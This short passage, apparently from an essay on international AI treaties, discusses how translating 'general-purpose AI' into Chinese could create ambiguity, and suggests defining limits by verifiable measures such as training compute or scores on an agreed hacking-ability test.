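A treaty whose Chinese text banned *tongyong rengong zhineng* might seem to ban general-purpose models that hundreds of millions of people already use. The two governments could also sign it with different ideas of what they had promised. Negotiators could avoid this by defining the limit by something inspectors can check, such as training compute or a model's score on an agreed test of hacking ability.
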